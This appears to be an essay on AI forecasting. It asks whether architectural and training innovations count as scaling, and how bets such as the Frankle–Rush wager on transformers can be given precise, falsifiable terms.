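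The trend test gives the opposite answer for a forecaster in 2017, since no earlier change in the architecture of language models had an effect comparable to the transformer's. The transformer's multiplier would also have been hard to predict. Gundlach and colleagues measured an advantage of 7.9× over the LSTM in their smallest comparison, and anyone who had treated that as constant would have underestimated the gain at 2023 scale by a factor of more than 40. Fitting scaling-law exponents at several scales would have helped, and a 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues had already used the basic technique on several kinds of network. But that study found little change in exponents between architectures, so forecasters would have had reason to expect a constant multiplier.

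How to count reasoning training depends even more on which trend the forecaster uses. The usual 3× a year comes from pre-training, so a forecaster can legitimately add a one-off gain for reasoning. Ho and Berg's central estimate of that gain is 10×, which equals about two years of progress at 3× a year. A trend in benchmark scores since 2024 already includes reasoning models, so adding the 10× would count the gain twice. With either trend, reasoning training counts as scaling under the returns test, because developers can keep using more compute for reinforcement learning and longer answers.

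Looped transformers pass every test, which is consistent with their modest gains. In Schwethelm and colleagues' experiments, the multiplier was predictable but below 1, so an innovation can count as scaling and still be a bad use of compute.

Coconut, a hidden-state reasoning method, uses an ordinary transformer, and attention still moves information between tokens. Judges using a rule based on architecture could therefore agree that it belongs to the current paradigm, but they would miss the important difference that its training must compute the hidden steps one at a time, so it fails the pipeline test. If developers ever used it at large scale, forecasts of training speed based on ordinary transformers would be much too optimistic.

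The hypothetical continual learner is a system that learns a new job from a small amount of experience and keeps what it has learned. People can learn this way. The article in Transformer reports that its writer needed 50 supervised hours of driving to qualify for a licence in Florida. A system that could learn to drive from similar experience would need a different kind of training data from today's systems, and its developer could no longer separate training from use.

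The multiplier for a model that keeps learning after release would depend on when someone tested it. On the day of release, it might do no better than a frozen model of the same size, which gives a multiplier of 1. After a month in an unfamiliar job, it might do things that no frozen model could do at any size, which would make the multiplier infinite. The real gap might be smaller, because a frozen model can keep notes or read earlier records, but nobody can measure it without building the system. Judges could still agree on whether such a system had arrived if the test specified the job, the amount of experience and the required score.

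The tests give different answers because they serve different purposes. A safety researcher who needs to know whether existing methods will still work might care most about the pipeline, while an investor in data centres might care about returns to compute. A forecaster extending an effective-compute trend should apply the trend test first, because it prevents double counting, and then use the predictability test to judge how far to trust the multiplier.

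### Can "scaling will suffice" be wrong?

Under a broad definition, people who say that scaling will suffice can explain any outcome. If AGI arrives through a radically different architecture, they can count its gains as effective compute. If AGI doesn't arrive, they can say that effective compute hasn't grown enough yet.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would bet that there is another architecture to be found that would improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, counts this as a retreat from scaling. But a trend fitted from 2012 already includes a gain of that size, so under the trend test such a discovery would count as continued scaling.

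The solution is to fix the definition, the date and the reference method before anyone knows the result. For example, a forecaster could make the following claim:

- By the end of 2030, an AI system will pass a named test of professional work.
- Its training will use at most 10²⁹ physical FLOP.
- All algorithmic improvements together will be worth at most 1,000× relative to the published OLMo-2 recipe (a little more than six years of progress at 3× a year).
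- No single improvement will be worth more than 10×.

This claim fails if no system passes, or if the one that does uses a new architecture worth 50×. It also fails if the OLMo-2 recipe plateaus below the required score, because the multiplier is then infinite. A different forecaster could set the limit for a single improvement at 30×, as long as they chose it beforehand.

The reference method should also be recent, because larger training runs alone would keep raising a multiplier measured against the LSTM.

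This reply works in principle but is hard to carry out. Nobody will train the OLMo-2 recipe with 1,000 times as much compute just to settle the question, so judges would have to extrapolate the multiplier, and their estimates could differ by a factor of ten or more. The forecaster can reduce the problem by also stating how to estimate the multiplier, for instance by giving the sizes of the test runs and the formula to fit to them. The claim would still be less precise than it looks, but it would no longer be true by definition.

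People who think a new paradigm is necessary also need to limit what counts as one. If every new training method or memory system qualifies, their prediction can't fail either. One market on Manifold, a prediction site where people trade with play money, depends on whether AGI needs a "fundamentally new architectural paradigm" beyond transformers. Without a definition of "fundamentally new", whoever resolves the market has to settle most of the dispute.

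### The Frankle–Rush wager

Rush's public bet with Jonathan Frankle, another AI researcher, shows how hard it is to write good criteria. According to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, the proposition is that on 1 January 2027 "a Transformer-like model will continue to hold the state-of-the-art position" on most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing. Frankle bet for it and Rush bet against it. The bet is still open, with less than three months left.

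Rush took his side partly because of S4, which performed well on several tasks and looked very different from a transformer. He had also prepared a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, and concluded that their core structure had not changed in any important way. But with about 1,500 days left in the bet, he said at Stanford that he expected to lose. Training a very large model requires years of planning, which makes developers cautious about major changes. He said the bet was as much about the sociology of science as about language processing.

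Frankle still felt "very good" about his position after o1 came out, according to TubeGraph, a site with automated podcast summaries. He reportedly thinks science advances in big leaps followed by periods of consolidation, so people shouldn't expect something to replace the transformer at any moment. He is also unsure whether transformers are fundamentally better than LSTMs or have just received more effort.

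The bet has a precise date but no precise definition of "Transformer-like." One trader on Manifold complained that the bet's website gave no details about what counted. Another had asked Rush about mixture-of-experts models and reported that he said they count if the experts are transformers. Someone else asked about hybrids such as Jamba, which alternates transformer and Mamba layers.

Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* has a more explicit rule, which counts a model as a transformer if attention layers move most of the information between tokens. Linear attention counts, but Mamba-type models don't. This rule is still hard to apply to the Olmo hybrid, which uses Gated DeltaNet in three-quarters of the layers that would otherwise contain attention. The model is a transformer if judges call Gated DeltaNet a form of linear attention, but not if they call it a recurrent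 layer, as its developers do. The rule also treats linear attention differently from state-space layers such as Mamba-2, although the two have very similar update rules.

"State-of-the-art" is also hard to apply. A judge can't classify a leading model whose developer keeps its design secret, and Fu remarked on Latent Space that outsiders don't necessarily know what architecture Google's Gemini uses. The choice of benchmarks could also decide a close contest between a transformer and a hybrid. Judging by Li and Merrill's results, copying exact passages would favour the transformer and following a changing situation would favour the hybrid.

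Two other markets, both on Manifold, handle these problems in different ways. *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* counts a contest that is too close to call as a win for transformers by default. *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* lists the components that a transformer-like model must have, but one person chooses the winning model by their own judgement. A default rule is probably better, because both sides know in advance who wins if the evidence is unclear.

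Forecasters disagree a lot about the outcome. The Manifold market on the wager stood at 64% in April 2026, up from 56% the previous August, according to an earlier copy of the page. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), which has the same target date, stood at 98% in November 2025 with 19 forecasters. Every transformer is presumably "Transformer-like", so the wager's proposition should be at least as likely as the one on Metaculus. Different beliefs about the technology therefore can't easily explain the gap. Some of it may come from low participation or the use of play money, and some from doubt about how the judges will treat hybrids.

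Frankle seems likely to win. Raschka reports in *Beyond Standard LLMs* that the largest and most capable open models, from DeepSeek R1 to MiniMax-M2, are still transformers that predict one token at a time. Even the main alternatives keep some attention layers, and many people would call those hybrids transformer-like.

A win for Frankle would be little evidence of whether scaling suffices, because the bet is about architecture, not how developers train models. Rush was unsure whether even a diffusion model made mostly of transformer blocks would count as a different architecture. Reasoning training is a clearer case, since it changed what models could do but kept the transformer. One trader on Manifold gave up a bet against transformers because they expected researchers to mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead.
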